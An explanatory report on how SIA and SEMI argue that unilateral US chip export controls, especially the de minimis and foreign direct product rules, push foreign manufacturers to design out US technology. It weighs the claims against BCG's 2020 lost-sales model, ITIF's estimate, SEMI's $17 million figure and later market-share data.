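# SIA and SEMI on Export Controls and the Designing-Out of US Technology

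## SIA, SEMI and the reach of US export rules abroad

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and SEMI are trade associations for the companies that make computer chips and the companies that supply them. Both have argued for years that US export controls on chips can be self-defeating. Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain buyers. The United States applies many of its chip controls to goods made in other countries, often before its allies have adopted similar restrictions. The associations warn that customers respond by dropping US suppliers. The industry calls this design-out, which means changing a product, production line or supplier list so that it no longer uses US technology.

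Knowing whose interests the associations represent and what the rules cover helps in judging the warning. A manufacturer in Japan or Taiwan can escape US jurisdiction only by removing something, and what it must remove varies greatly from rule to rule.

### The two associations

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) speaks mainly for chip companies. SIA told the Senate Finance Committee that it represents 99% of the US chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of chip firms elsewhere (Isaacs, 2025, *Trade in Critical Supply Chains*). It reserves charter membership for chip designers and manufacturers headquartered in the United States, according to its *Join SIA* page. Foreign chip companies can join if they have a significant US presence, and companies in the supply chain have a separate membership class.

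These firms depend on exports. In comments to the US government in January 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) said that overseas markets account for more than 80% of US chip sales and that China alone accounted for 36% of US chip revenue in 2021. Chip manufacturers also buy chipmaking equipment, the machines used to manufacture, inspect and test chips, so a control on equipment affects them differently than it affects the companies that build the machines.

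SEMI covers more of the supply side. It dates from 1970, and its members provide equipment, materials and design software to chip factories around the world. SEMI (2025) counted over 3,000 member companies in October 2025. A SEMI press release of May 2026 gives over 4,000 but omits the word "member", so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Many of these companies compete across borders. In 2025 SEMI's members re-elected to its board the heads of Lam Research, a US toolmaker, and Tokyo Electron, Lam's Japanese rival. SEMI's *International Board of Directors* also lists members from Nikon and Advantest, two other Japanese companies. A second SEMI leadership board includes Applied Materials of the United States and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon.

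This makes export controls an awkward subject for SEMI. If the United States bars Lam from selling a machine to a Chinese factory and Japan still lets Tokyo Electron sell one, Lam loses the order and Tokyo Electron may well win it. If Japan then adopts the same ban, or the United States extends its own ban to Japanese machines, Tokyo Electron loses the sale too. SEMI has to find a position that both members can accept. It describes itself as "country neutral", and John Cooney, its vice president for global advocacy, writes that it opposes "unilateral actions that fail to recognize the global nature of semiconductor manufacturing". After SEMI filed comments on the US controls of October 2022, Cooney said that the filing conveyed observations and opinions and did not depart from SEMI's belief in free trade. SIA was freer to ask openly for allied governments to impose matching controls, and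 did so in 2023.

### How US rules reach goods made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines which goods these controls cover. These goods include everything in the United States, all US-origin goods anywhere in the world, and some goods that foreign companies make abroad. The controls cover those foreign-made goods because of what they contain or how they were made. Controls that apply outside the United States are called extraterritorial.

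Whether a seller needs a licence for an item under US jurisdiction depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the use. Sellers often need one because the buyer is on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations to which nobody may send covered items without a licence. Cinelli (2024) explained to a congressional commission in *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* that the restrictions vary from entry to entry, and that BIS sometimes grants licences even where its policy is a presumption of denial. The list applies only to items under US jurisdiction, so escaping that jurisdiction is valuable to a foreign supplier because it can then sell to a listed company without US permission.

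The de minimis rule concerns a product's contents. It covers an item made abroad when controlled US content exceeds a set share of the item's value, which for most destinations, including China, is 25%. Take a device that a Japanese company sells to a Chinese customer for $100:

- With $20 of controlled US parts, the US share is 20% and the device falls outside the rule.
- With $30 of controlled US parts, the share is 30% and the rule covers the device.

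At exactly $25 the device would still be exempt. For embargoed countries the threshold drops to 10%.

A US part counts as "controlled" only if it would need a licence to go to the destination country, and the calculation leaves out restrictions aimed at particular buyers, such as the Entity List. A US component that can normally go to China without a licence therefore adds nothing to the total, even when the final customer is a listed company. US technology used to design or produce the device does not count either. The company with the $30 device would need to replace only $5 worth of controlled parts, and the replacements could be US parts that need no licence.

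The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) cited reports that BIS was considering a stricter rule, with a 10% threshold that would also count uncontrolled US parts. Both versions of the device would have exceeded that threshold.

Some products have no threshold. Many types of chipmaking equipment bound for China come under US jurisdiction if they contain a single US-origin chip of a specified kind, unless an exclusion from the licence requirement applies. If the $100 device were one of these machines, a single $1 chip of that kind would bring it under US jurisdiction.

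Even if the Japanese company removes every US part, a foreign direct product rule can still cover the device, because this kind of rule depends on the technology, software or equipment used to make the device. The device may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or it may come from a factory in which a "major component" is itself the direct product of such technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A machine built in a third country also counts if it is the direct product of the specified US technology.

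Each of these rules also depends on the product's destination or the parties involved. The rule written for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, applies to companies whose Entity List entries are marked "footnote 1". It covers the device if the seller knows that such a company is a party to the sale, or that the device will go into something such a company makes or orders. So the $100 device with no US parts needs a US licence if the buyer is Huawei and an essential machine on the production line traces back to the specified US technology. The Huawei rule would not cover the same device sold to a Japanese carmaker.

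To escape the rule and keep Huawei as a customer, the manufacturer would have to replace the covered design software and every essential machine that meets the test. It could instead keep the machines and turn down the order, which is the result BIS wants.

The rules are harder for foreign toolmakers to avoid. A chipmaking machine can be covered because it contains a chip made in a factory that uses covered equipment. A toolmaker could buy no US parts and use no US machines, and its product could still be covered because its Taiwanese controller chip was made using a US machine. To avoid this, the toolmaker would need a chip supplier whose factory was also free of covered equipment. Such suppliers are probably scarce, because US firms are strong in several kinds of chipmaking tool.

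| Rule | What brings a foreign-made product under it | What the maker must remove to escape |
|---|---|---|
| 25% de minimis rule | Controlled US content above 25% of the product's value | Enough controlled content to get down to 25% |
| Zero threshold for certain chipmaking equipment | Any US-origin chip of a specified kind inside the machine | Every such chip |
| Huawei foreign direct product rule | Specified US technology or software, or essential equipment derived from it, used in production | The covered software and technology, and every essential machine derived from them |
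| Foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment | The same kinds of link, or a chip inside the machine that came from a factory with covered equipment | All of those links, including the chips |

A manufacturer has to avoid every rule that could apply to its sale, so getting under the 25% threshold may not help. In January 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association counted nine types of foreign direct product rule. The text of 17 August 2026 contains thirteen, counted the same way. Several of these concern Russia, Iran or military goods and have little to do with this dispute.

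### The rules the associations were answering

Six US actions between 2019 and 2024 account for most of the argument:

- **May 2019:** BIS put Huawei on the Entity List.
- **May 2020:** BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to certain items made abroad from Huawei's own designs or technology.
- **August 2020:** BIS dropped the link to Huawei's designs, so that the rule could also reach other companies' chips sold to Huawei.
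- **October 2022:** BIS restricted advanced chips, supercomputer items and equipment for making advanced chips in China.
- **October 2023:** BIS revised those controls, added types of equipment and set a zero threshold for certain lithography machines.
- **December 2024:** BIS created the foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, with matching zero thresholds for machines that contain US chips.

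The United States imposed the October 2022 package unilaterally. The package used foreign direct product rules for advanced chips, supercomputers and some listed companies, but not for chipmaking equipment in general. For about two years, an equipment supplier based in neither the United States nor China could therefore often stay outside US jurisdiction by keeping its controlled US content low. The package also restricted what US citizens and companies could do to support advanced chip production in China, so foreign firms had to consider their American staff as well as their US parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) adjusted those restrictions to avoid unduly stopping Americans from working for companies headquartered in closely allied countries.

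Allied governments also restricted exports of some of the same machines. Japan added advanced lithography and other chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same in September 2024. The US zero threshold for lithography machines does not apply when the exporting country also controls the machine. Plurilateral controls, which the main producer countries impose together, reduce the incentive to remove US parts, because a Dutch company gains little by doing so if it needs a licence from the Dutch government anyway.

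The extraterritorial provisions from these rules were still in the regulations on 17 August 2026, some in amended form. BIS has since changed the chip controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced computing items used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for shipments of such items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered customers.

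In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms. The change would also widen the foreign direct product rules tied to the list, but BIS suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027.

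### Lost sales, Chinese replacement and removal elsewhere

People on both sides of this debate often run together three things that can happen after a new control.

A US company may lose a sale because the rules forbid it, as when BIS refuses a California toolmaker a licence to fill an order from a Shanghai factory. This direct cost of the control can be large, but it is not design-out, since the factory may go without the machine.

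The Chinese buyer may instead switch to a Chinese or third-country supplier, which is design-out by the target of the control. How easily it can switch depends on foreign availability, meaning whether a supplier that US controls do not cover offers a comparable product. The Semiconductor Industry Association described this kind of design-out in July 2020, when it told BIS that the Entity List had already given Huawei reasons to design out US products.

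Finally, a company outside China may remove US technology from its own products or factories to escape US jurisdiction. For example, a Korean chipmaker might choose a Japanese testing machine over a US one so that its chips are not covered by a foreign direct product rule. This is also design-out, and it is the kind that the extraterritorial rules could plausibly cause by themselves, since without them the Korean company would have no US jurisdiction to escape.

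One order can lead to all three. The California company loses the Shanghai sale, the factory turns to a Japanese supplier, and the Japanese supplier removes the US chips from its machine so that it can deliver. The three leave different evidence, though. A fall in US revenue from China could come from a ban alone, and a rise in Chinese toolmakers' sales could come from Beijing's own wish for self-sufficiency. Showing removal outside China requires evidence that third-country companies changed their parts, machines or suppliers, and some reason to think US jurisdiction was why. Removal also does damage outside China, because when the Korean chipmaker passes over the US testing machine, the American supplier loses a sale in South Korea that no export control had forbidden.

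## The 2020 BCG study of lost chip sales to China

In 2020 the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published an SIA-commissioned estimate of what US restrictions on sales to China could cost American chip companies. Varas and Varadarajan, in *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, state that BCG alone is responsible for the analysis and conclusions. They say they make no policy recommendations, but that their findings support a more "targeted and multilateral approach", much like the one SIA would ask for in 2023.

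The study covers lost chip sales to Chinese customers and Chinese replacement of US suppliers. It does not cover chipmaking equipment or estimate how many companies outside China would remove US technology from their own products or factories.

### Which US chips could Chinese customers replace?

Varas and Varadarajan divided the 2018 world chip market of $474 billion into 32 product lines, such as graphics processors, flash memory and image sensors, and estimated how much of each line went to device makers in each region. Chinese device makers bought $109 billion of chips, or 23% of the world total. That figure excludes chips that foreign brands ship to Chinese factories, such as those in Apple's iPhones. Including them brings the Chinese market to about $160 billion, which helps explain why SIA's figures for dependence on China are usually higher than BCG's.

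US companies supplied about 45% of what the Chinese device makers bought, which came to $49 billion, or 22% of US chip revenue. The dollar figure is an estimate, because nobody publishes full data on sales of each product to Chinese companies. BCG mostly assumed that US suppliers' share of a product line in China matched their share worldwide.

BCG found established non-US suppliers for 73% of Chinese demand, but most of those suppliers were not Chinese. Only one product line, worth 5% of demand, had a Chinese supplier with more than 10% of the world market. Ten more lines, worth 23%, had smaller Chinese suppliers. For another twelve, worth 45%, the established alternatives were in Europe or elsewhere in Asia. The remaining nine, worth 27%, had no established alternative and included the main processors for computers and data centres.

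The model then needs a rule for how far a Chinese company would switch if it could still legally buy American. The authors assumed that it would replace:

- 50% to 100% of its US purchases where a non-US rival holds at least 10% of the world market;
- 30% to 40% where no rival is that large but the small ones together reach 10%;
- nothing where US firms hold more than 90%.

BCG assumed that a Chinese buyer with only one alternative to its US suppliers would leave 30% to 50% of its order with them. For example, a phone maker that is not on the Entity List might buy $100 million of US radio chips but fear that Washington will restrict it next. If the only alternative were a Japanese supplier with 15% of the world market, the phone maker would move $50 million to $70 million of its order to Japan.

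These percentages are judgements rather than estimates based on past switching, and a 10% world share does not show whether the Japanese company has spare capacity or a chip that performs as well. The study's appendix also has a stricter rule, under which US suppliers keep their whole share wherever no single rival reaches 10%. That conflicts with the 30% to 40% rule, and it is unclear which rule produced the final figures.

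In the model, companies on the Entity List have no such choice and replace every US chip, even if the substitute is worse. The study's main real-world example is Huawei's Mate 30 phone, from September 2019. Huawei replaced US components worth about 15% of the phone's chip content, partly with its own designs and partly with chips from suppliers in other regions. The following month it announced that it had begun making 5G base stations without US components.

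### The two scenarios

In the first scenario, the restrictions in force in early 2020 stay in place. Huawei and the other listed companies stop buying US chips, and other Chinese companies buy fewer as a precaution. In the second, the United States bans all chip sales to Chinese device makers and to foreign manufacturers that assemble products in China. Both scenarios start from 2018, when US firms had revenue of $226 billion and 48% of the world market.

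| | Existing restrictions stay | Full ban |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts in Chinese device makers' own market share | −$1 billion | +$4 billion |
| Chinese customers replace US chips | −$27 billion | −$62 billion |
| Later effect of R&D cuts | −$8 billion | −$25 billion |
| Total change in US revenue | −$36 billion (16%) | −$83 billion (37%) |
| US revenue afterwards | $190 billion | $143 billion |
| US share of the world market | 40% | 30% |

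The $27 billion combines forced replacement by listed companies with voluntary replacement by other companies. Varas and Varadarajan describe replacement in this scenario as mainly voluntary. If they are right, most of the loss comes from Chinese companies that the United States had not restricted.

Under a full ban, all customers who replace US chips do so because they have to. The $62 billion is more than the $49 billion that US firms earned from Chinese device makers, probably because the modelled ban also covers foreign companies that assemble in China.

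The share figures are the revenue figures divided by the 2018 world market of $474 billion: $190 billion gives 40%, and $143 billion gives 30%. The model therefore holds the world market constant, so every dollar that US firms lose goes to a competitor. This makes the model easier to follow, but it means the dollar figures are not forecasts of actual revenue in 2022 or 2025. In a growing market, US firms could lose share and still earn more than before.

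The 2018 starting point also makes the restrictions look more damaging than they would be by themselves. China already had a programme, Made in China 2025, to replace foreign chips with domestic ones. BCG estimated that this programme alone would reduce US firms' world share by 2 to 5 percentage points. In the first scenario, US firms lose 8 points, of which 4 go to Chinese suppliers and 4 to South Korea, Japan, Europe and others. By BCG's account, only the share lost to third countries is wholly additional to the effect of China's programme. The programme could explain 2 to 4 of the points that go to Chinese suppliers, which leaves 4 to 6 of the 8 points attributable to the restrictions.

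### Does market access pay for research?

The last loss in each scenario depends on an argument SIA still makes, that foreign sales pay for American research. Chips are expensive to design, and a company with more customers can spread that cost over more sales. Varas and Varadarajan put US companies' R&D at 17% of revenue in 2018 and exports at about 80%. Research leads to better chips, which bring in more sales and higher margins, which pay for more research. Losing the Chinese market would reverse this process.

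SIA made the same case to the US Trade Representative in 2026. According to SIA figures reported in Opportimes' *Top 5 Facts About the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2026), just over 70% of US chip revenue in 2025 came from foreign customers, and companies reinvest about 20% of revenue in R&D on average.

BCG models the effect in two steps. First, companies cut R&D. In the first scenario, R&D spending falls by $5 billion a year, or 13%, if companies keep it at the same proportion of revenue. If they also try to protect returns to shareholders, the cut could reach $10 billion, or 25%. Under a full ban, the range is 30% to 60%. Then US products fall behind and lose customers outside China as well, which accounts for the $8 billion and the $25 billion.

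The study's historical example is telecoms equipment. Lucent, Nortel and Motorola led that industry in 2000. Their combined revenue fell 45% by 2005, and because they kept spending 12% of it on R&D, their research budgets fell by about 45% too. European competitors later bought all three. This is good evidence that a long fall in revenue can damage research, but it isn't evidence about export controls, since the fall began when the dot-com bubble burst.

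According to SIA's *2025 Factbook* (2025), chip sales fell steeply in 2001 and 2002, but spending on R&D and equipment did not fall at the same rate. Companies kept investing because they expected demand to return. They might behave differently if they thought they had lost China for good, so the assumption that they would cut spending in proportion to sales seems reasonable over a decade, but it is weaker for the first two or three years.

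### Huawei and the foreign suppliers

Varas and Varadarajan also assume that US companies stop all sales to listed Chinese firms, wherever the chips are made. They acknowledge that this was stricter than the law. A US company could still sell Huawei a chip from an Asian factory if the chip stayed under the 25% de minimis threshold, and BIS could license sales that the rules covered. Any such sales would make the real loss smaller than the modelled one.

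A third assumption matters more for the design-out argument. In describing how China would cope with a full ban, BCG assumes that Asian and European chip companies keep their US design software and US machines and remain free to sell to Chinese customers. The first scenario also depends on this assumption, since half of the lost US revenue goes to suppliers outside China.

Huawei could replace a US chip by designing its own or buying from another foreign supplier, as the Mate 30 showed. BIS restricted both options in 2020 by widening the foreign direct product rule, first to chips made from Huawei's own designs in May and then to other companies' chips in August. A Korean or Taiwanese manufacturer could keep its US machines, but making chips with them could now mean it needed a US licence to sell to Huawei.

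If foreign suppliers cannot sell to Huawei either, they do not gain the revenue that US firms lose, and the US share of the world market falls by less than forecast. At the extreme, if no other supplier had gained any of the $36 billion that US firms lost in the first scenario, US firms would have had $190 billion of a $438 billion market, or 43% instead of 40%.

The other effect hurts US suppliers of equipment and software rather than US chip suppliers. A foreign manufacturer that wants to sell to Huawei now has a reason to remove US tools from its production line. In BCG's model, the manufacturer has no such reason, because using US tools never stops it from selling to China.

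### The forecast and the record

Varas and Varadarajan expected most of the first scenario's effect within two to three years, because phones and computers have short product cycles. On that timeline, the US share should have been close to 40% by about 2023.

The US share of world chip sales has not fallen as the study forecast. In September 2021 SIA's *New Report Highlights Strength of U.S. Semiconductor Industry and Continued Challenges* (2021) put the share at 47%, and SIA gives 50.4% for 2024. LaRocca (2026), in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, reports that US companies took 53.4% of world sales in 2025, their highest share since 1984. LaRocca is SIA's director of market research, so this figure comes from the association that commissioned the forecast.

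| | 2018 | Forecast: restrictions stay | Forecast: full ban, near term | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share | 48% | 40% | 30% | 53.4% (2025) |
| US revenue | $226 billion | $190 billion | $143 billion | $425 billion (2025) |
| US R&D | $40 billion | $30–35 billion | $16–28 billion | $76.8 billion (2025) |
| South Korea's share | 24% | 26% | 31% | 21.1% (2024) |
| China's share | 3% | 7% | 10% | 4.5% (2024) |

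The R&D figures are only roughly comparable, because BCG counted the 20 largest US companies and SIA's total may cover more. But a difference in counting can't explain such a large gap. US research spending rose substantially during the years when the model projected a decline.

US firms also kept a large share of the Chinese market, with 50.7% of chip sales there in 2024, according to SIA. That figure includes chips for foreign brands that assemble in China, so it could hide some decline in US sales to Chinese device makers. SIA attributes part of the decline in shipments to China since 2022 to export controls.

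The restrictions may still have done harm, because the right comparison is with what US firms would have sold without them, which nobody can observe. The first scenario assumed that the rules of early 2020 would stay in place, but BIS tightened the Huawei rule that year and restricted advanced chips in 2022. The second assumed a total ban, which the United States has never imposed. US firms can still sell many ordinary chips to most Chinese buyers, and licences allow some further sales. The actual policy was therefore harsher than the first scenario for some products, but much milder overall than the second.

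Neither scenario included the AI boom that followed, which greatly increased demand for processors, where US companies were already strongest. According to SIA, chip sales in the Americas rose 45% in 2024 while sales in China fell 1%. Growth like that could hide a large loss in China. But if the restrictions had reduced US firms' share of the world market by the full 8 points by 2025, those firms would otherwise have been heading for about 61%, above the 45% to 50% that BCG gave as their long-run share. The boom makes a higher share possible, but a hidden loss of 8 points is a large assumption.

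The 2026 figures will be even harder to interpret because memory prices have risen sharply. IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026) reports the December forecast of World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, the industry's statistics body, which puts the 2026 world market at $1.803 trillion, more than double the 2025 total, with memory at $1.02 trillion. Gartner (2026), a research firm, expected in August that memory would make up 54% of chip revenue in 2026, up from 27% in 2025.

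South Korea's two big chip companies, Samsung and SK hynix, are leaders in memory, so higher memory prices could make the country's market share jump. DIGITIMES forecast in January that the United States would stay first overall, but that South Korea would come close to it among companies that both design and manufacture chips. Such a gain would appear to confirm BCG's forecast, even though memory prices would be its main cause. Varas and Varadarajan knew of this problem and adjusted their own market-share chart for the memory price rises of 2016 to 2018.

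Data on individual products can be more informative than national totals. The study named YMTC, a Chinese company founded in 2016, as one hoping for a breakthrough in flash memory. In the third quarter of 2026, YMTC had 13% of world flash revenue and 16% of shipments, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 권 (2026), *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위*. That puts it above BCG's 10% threshold for an established supplier. Chinese customers now have a domestic alternative in a product that Micron and other US companies sell. But Beijing wanted such an alternative before the export controls began, so YMTC's growth does not show how much the controls contributed.

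### ITIF's estimate of a full break

Five years later, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, also modelled a complete loss of the Chinese market. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimates that US firms would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut R&D by $14 billion, or 24%. Long advises keeping chip controls to a minimum. Like BCG's second scenario, ITIF's is hypothetical, and Long notes that actual US controls have been limited.

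Long uses a simpler method than BCG. It assumes that US firms lose all their chip sales to China, which made up 50.7% of the country's $151 billion demand in 2024, and divides those sales among competitors according to their existing share of each type of chip. South Korean firms gain $21 billion and Chinese firms only $9 billion. BCG gave China a much larger share of the gains because it assumed that Chinese buyers would favour domestic suppliers where they could.

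The two models estimate similar direct losses as a share of US chip revenue. Long's $77 billion is 24% of 2024 revenue, and BCG's $62 billion of forced replacement was 27% of 2018 revenue. BCG reached 37% mainly by adding the sales that US firms would later lose through weaker research. The most alarming part of its estimate therefore depends on the R&D argument, the part that the record since 2020 supports least.

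Long estimates a loss of about $8 billion from restrictions limited to the Entity List, against BCG's $36 billion. Long assumed that the list would cost US firms 10% of their Chinese revenue and did not model the precautionary switching that is the main source of loss in BCG's first scenario, so the lower figure does not reflect a finding by ITIF that the list is less harmful.

Long also assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule. Foreign competitors can therefore take over every lost US sale, as they could in BCG's model, without removing American machines from their factories.

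## Why SIA and SEMI say the rules push customers to drop US technology

BCG's 2020 model let Asian and European chipmakers keep their American machines and still sell to anyone in China. The associations' argument about the foreign direct product rule starts where that assumption fails. SIA made it most fully on 13 January 2023, in a filing to BIS on the October 2022 controls. The argument is spread over several comments there, but it comes down to this:

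1. A foreign direct product rule binds a foreign company only while that company uses US technology, so the rule rewards the company for replacing it.
2. The rules are so complicated, and future ones so hard to predict, that companies also avoid US brands when no rule applies.
3. Suppliers outside the rules take the sales that US companies lose, and spend the income on research.
4. A rule that other countries do not share therefore works less well over time and leaves US industry weaker.

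Only the first two premises are about companies outside China removing US technology. The third could be true even if none of them did, because a rival can fill an order that BIS has forbidden an American company to fill.

### The reward for replacing US technology

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) told BIS that foreign direct product rules are "only effective so long as foreign companies continue to use" US technology, software or equipment. A Korean chipmaker offered an order by Huawei can apply for a US licence, turn down the order, or remove the US inputs that bring its chips under the rule. An American chipmaker does not have that last option. SIA concluded that unilateral rules create a market incentive to design out US technology over time.

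In July 2020 the Semiconductor Industry Association said that US companies led in chip design software and in several kinds of tool, including those that etch, coat and measure wafers, so for a foreign manufacturer "short-term alternatives will be challenging to source". In the long term, it said, the manufacturer would buy whatever foreign substitutes existed and, where none existed, invest in developing them.

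SIA conceded in its 2023 filing that the time needed to replace US items varies greatly. Some "can be replaced overnight", it wrote, while others will take many years, "if not longer". It did not say which items were in each group. SIA came closest to giving an example of an easily replaced item in April 2024, when it asked BIS to exempt mass-market encryption products from controls on supplies for making chipmaking equipment in China. It said foreign suppliers could easily replace the US versions. Design software and the most specialised machines would presumably take much longer to replace.

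This concession weakens the first premise more than SIA acknowledges. The Huawei rule applies until a manufacturer has replaced every essential covered machine. Suppose a factory uses ten kinds of covered machine and Japanese companies make good substitutes for nine. Replacing those nine would be expensive, and the tenth would still bring all the factory's chips under the rule. A sensible manufacturer would therefore start only if it expected to replace all ten. The strength of the incentive depends on the machine that is hardest to replace, and it is greatest for companies that are building new lines or already use few US inputs. Under the de minimis rule, by contrast, each controlled part a company removes brings it closer to the 25% threshold.

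Escaping the rules also benefits only companies that want the restricted business. A Taiwanese factory that makes chips for German carmakers, for example, gains nothing by escaping the Huawei rule.

BIS can also respond to this kind of argument by broadening a rule, because a complaint that a rule has a gap is also a reason to close the gap. In July 2020 SIA pointed out that Huawei could get around the first version of the Huawei rule by buying ready-made chips from US companies' foreign competitors, which would fund those competitors' research. SIA wanted BIS to license US companies to sell Huawei non-sensitive products that were clearly available abroad. The following month BIS extended the rule to the foreign competitors' chips. SIA's comment may or may not have influenced that decision.

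### Avoiding US brands when no rule applies

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) wrote in 2023 that the "psychological impact" of the rules, meaning the fear and confusion they cause, may in many cases "far exceed the direct regulatory impact".

The filing says that to find out whether a foreign-made product falls under most of the foreign direct product rules, a seller has to know whether any of the equipment that made it came from particular US technology. This includes machines that left the United States years ago without a licence or any paperwork about that technology. Few people understand both the regulations and the supply chain well enough to work this out. A company without such an expert may decide it is safest to buy from a non-US brand, even though the rules would have let it buy American. SIA adds that checking can cost more than the profit on a sale.

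In January 2025 BIS told chip manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that many advanced chips were restricted unless they could show otherwise. One way to do so involves showing that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. But chips also contain dummy transistors, which do no computing and only keep the layers even during manufacturing. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS had given no guidance on whether to count them.

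However, a product's brand does not reliably show whether it falls under US jurisdiction, because the rules cover some Japanese machines and exclude some American parts. A customer that switches away from a US brand might therefore pay more and still be under US jurisdiction. This does not refute SIA's claim, which is about customers who misunderstand the rules, but such misunderstandings should become rarer as companies learn.

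Fear of future rules is harder to dispel, because chip companies plan years ahead and nobody buying a machine today can be sure what BIS will restrict in 2030. SIA said in January 2023 that uncertainty about future controls was "at an all-time high", and Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Uncertainty Is at ‘All Time High,’ Chip Industry Official Says* (2023) reports that the industry made the same complaint that December. By then the industry was telling the Biden administration that uncertainty was leading more foreign customers to avoid advanced US technology.

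BIS could reduce over-compliance without giving up any control, for example by writing simpler rules or publishing its long-term plans. SIA also asked it to list the Chinese factories covered by the October 2022 rules, so that suppliers would not each have to investigate. These steps would not affect the incentive to replace US technology, which even a perfectly clear rule would create.

In an April 2024 filing, SIA objected to remarks by BIS that seemed to treat lawful steps to avoid a licence requirement as illegal evasion. It said the remarks worried its members and their customers. Removing US parts from a product before selling it to China would seem to be one such lawful step. SIA did not mention design-out at that point in the filing, but it was in effect defending foreign customers' right to remove US technology from their products, as it warns they will.

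### Who takes the sales

SIA adds that when a foreign competitor fills an order a US company had to refuse, the Chinese factory still gets the technology Washington wanted to keep from it. The further claim, that income from such sales decides who wins the next round of research, is the one BCG modelled in 2020, and it has the same weaknesses here.

The Semiconductor Industry Association says allied controls have not fully solved the problem. It told BIS in January 2024 that other governments had adopted similar lists of controlled products but not the US restrictions on particular buyers and uses. A Dutch company may therefore be free to sell an ordinary spare part that no government lists to a Chinese factory that an American company cannot supply.

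The same filing argues that controls can create competitors by covering too much. When they apply only to the most advanced products, a Chinese supplier has a small protected market and little reason to spend heavily on catching up. Extending them to lower-performance products gives that supplier a much larger market. Spending $300 million to develop a machine makes no sense if Chinese factories will buy only $100 million worth, but it may be a good investment if they will buy $2 billion worth. This is a reasonable argument for narrow controls, but it concerns replacement by Chinese suppliers. Matching controls in Japan and the Netherlands would enlarge the protected market further, so the argument is in tension with SIA's main request that allies join the controls.

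### From an incentive to an accomplished fact

The Semiconductor Industry Association's (SIA) claim that the rules push customers away from US technology grew stronger between 2020 and 2024. In July 2020 it was mostly a prediction. In October 2023, SIA wrote in *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023) that broad unilateral controls encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere. In two filings in January 2024, one on advanced chips and one on chipmaking equipment, it wrote that the rules "accelerate the design-out" of American products and technology around the world.

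| Date | SIA's claim about foreign companies |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | The Huawei rule "almost certainly" gives chip manufacturers a long-term reason not to use US tools |
| January 2023 | They "often" design out or avoid US content |
| October 2023 | Broad unilateral controls encourage them to look elsewhere |
| January 2024 | Many are "increasingly" choosing non-US suppliers, and the rules accelerate this |
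| March 2025 | Many customers around the world are moving to non-US chip suppliers |

The evidence did not grow at the same rate. The January 2024 filings cite evidence such as a Huawei phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip and the share of equipment orders that Chinese toolmakers were winning at home, but all of it is about China replacing foreign suppliers. SIA described a motive for customers outside China to drop US technology and said that many were acting on it, but it did not name one that had switched. It also cited the machine tool and satellite industries as precedents, without going into detail.

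SIA may have good reasons for not naming companies. A Korean company that removed US machines so that it could supply Huawei would hardly want its former supplier to tell BIS, and the supplier may hope to win the customer back. So the missing names don't show that nobody switched. Without them, though, readers have to take SIA's word for the most important claim in its filings.

Another passage in the January 2024 filings makes rapid switching look less likely. In asking BIS to treat competing licence applications alike, SIA said that chips are tightly integrated into finished products, so "second sourcing" (lining up another supplier) is difficult and expensive and "therefore rarely occurs". If that is right, few customers will take a US chip out of a product they already make, and they are more likely to drop US suppliers when they design the next one.

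The two passages can both be true, and together they imply a slow process that would be hard to see in sales figures at first and hard to reverse later. A phone maker that chooses a Taiwanese radio chip in 2024 might keep it for the life of the model, even if BIS lifts its restrictions in 2025. SIA could fairly say that waiting for sales figures to prove design-out means waiting too long. But a slow process also makes it hard to know, 15 months after the October 2022 rules, whether design-out was already accelerating.

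### SEMI's $17 million

SEMI (2020) gives the associations' only dollar figure for the sales at risk. In March 2020 it warned President Trump that the rules then under discussion could lead to the design-out of US technology. It estimated the sales at risk at more than $21 billion a year, the US share (about 40%) of an expected $53 billion market for chipmaking equipment outside the United States. This figure covers all the sales the rules might affect and is not a forecast of losses.

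In August, after BIS widened the Huawei rule, SEMI (2020) said that the narrower rule of 15 May "had already resulted in $17 million lost sales" to firms unrelated to Huawei, as it had told BIS on 14 July. In the August statement, SEMI does not identify the customers or explain how it calculated the figure and how it knew that the rule was why they did not buy.

The $17 million loss SEMI described covers no more than the first two months of the rule. US toolmakers sell $21 billion of equipment abroad in a year, or about $3.5 billion every two months, so the loss was about 0.5% of sales. At the same rate, it would be roughly $100 million over a full year. These estimates are approximate because the $17 million seems to include design software and the $21 billion does not.

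Two months is also a very short time to observe customers replacing factory equipment. Some of the lost sales may have been orders that customers postponed while they worked out what the rule meant, and others may have been the start of a larger shift away from US technology. SEMI's description "unrelated to Huawei" could also fit a Chinese chipmaker that feared it would be next on the Entity List, so the $17 million could include Chinese companies replacing US technology as well as third-country companies avoiding it.

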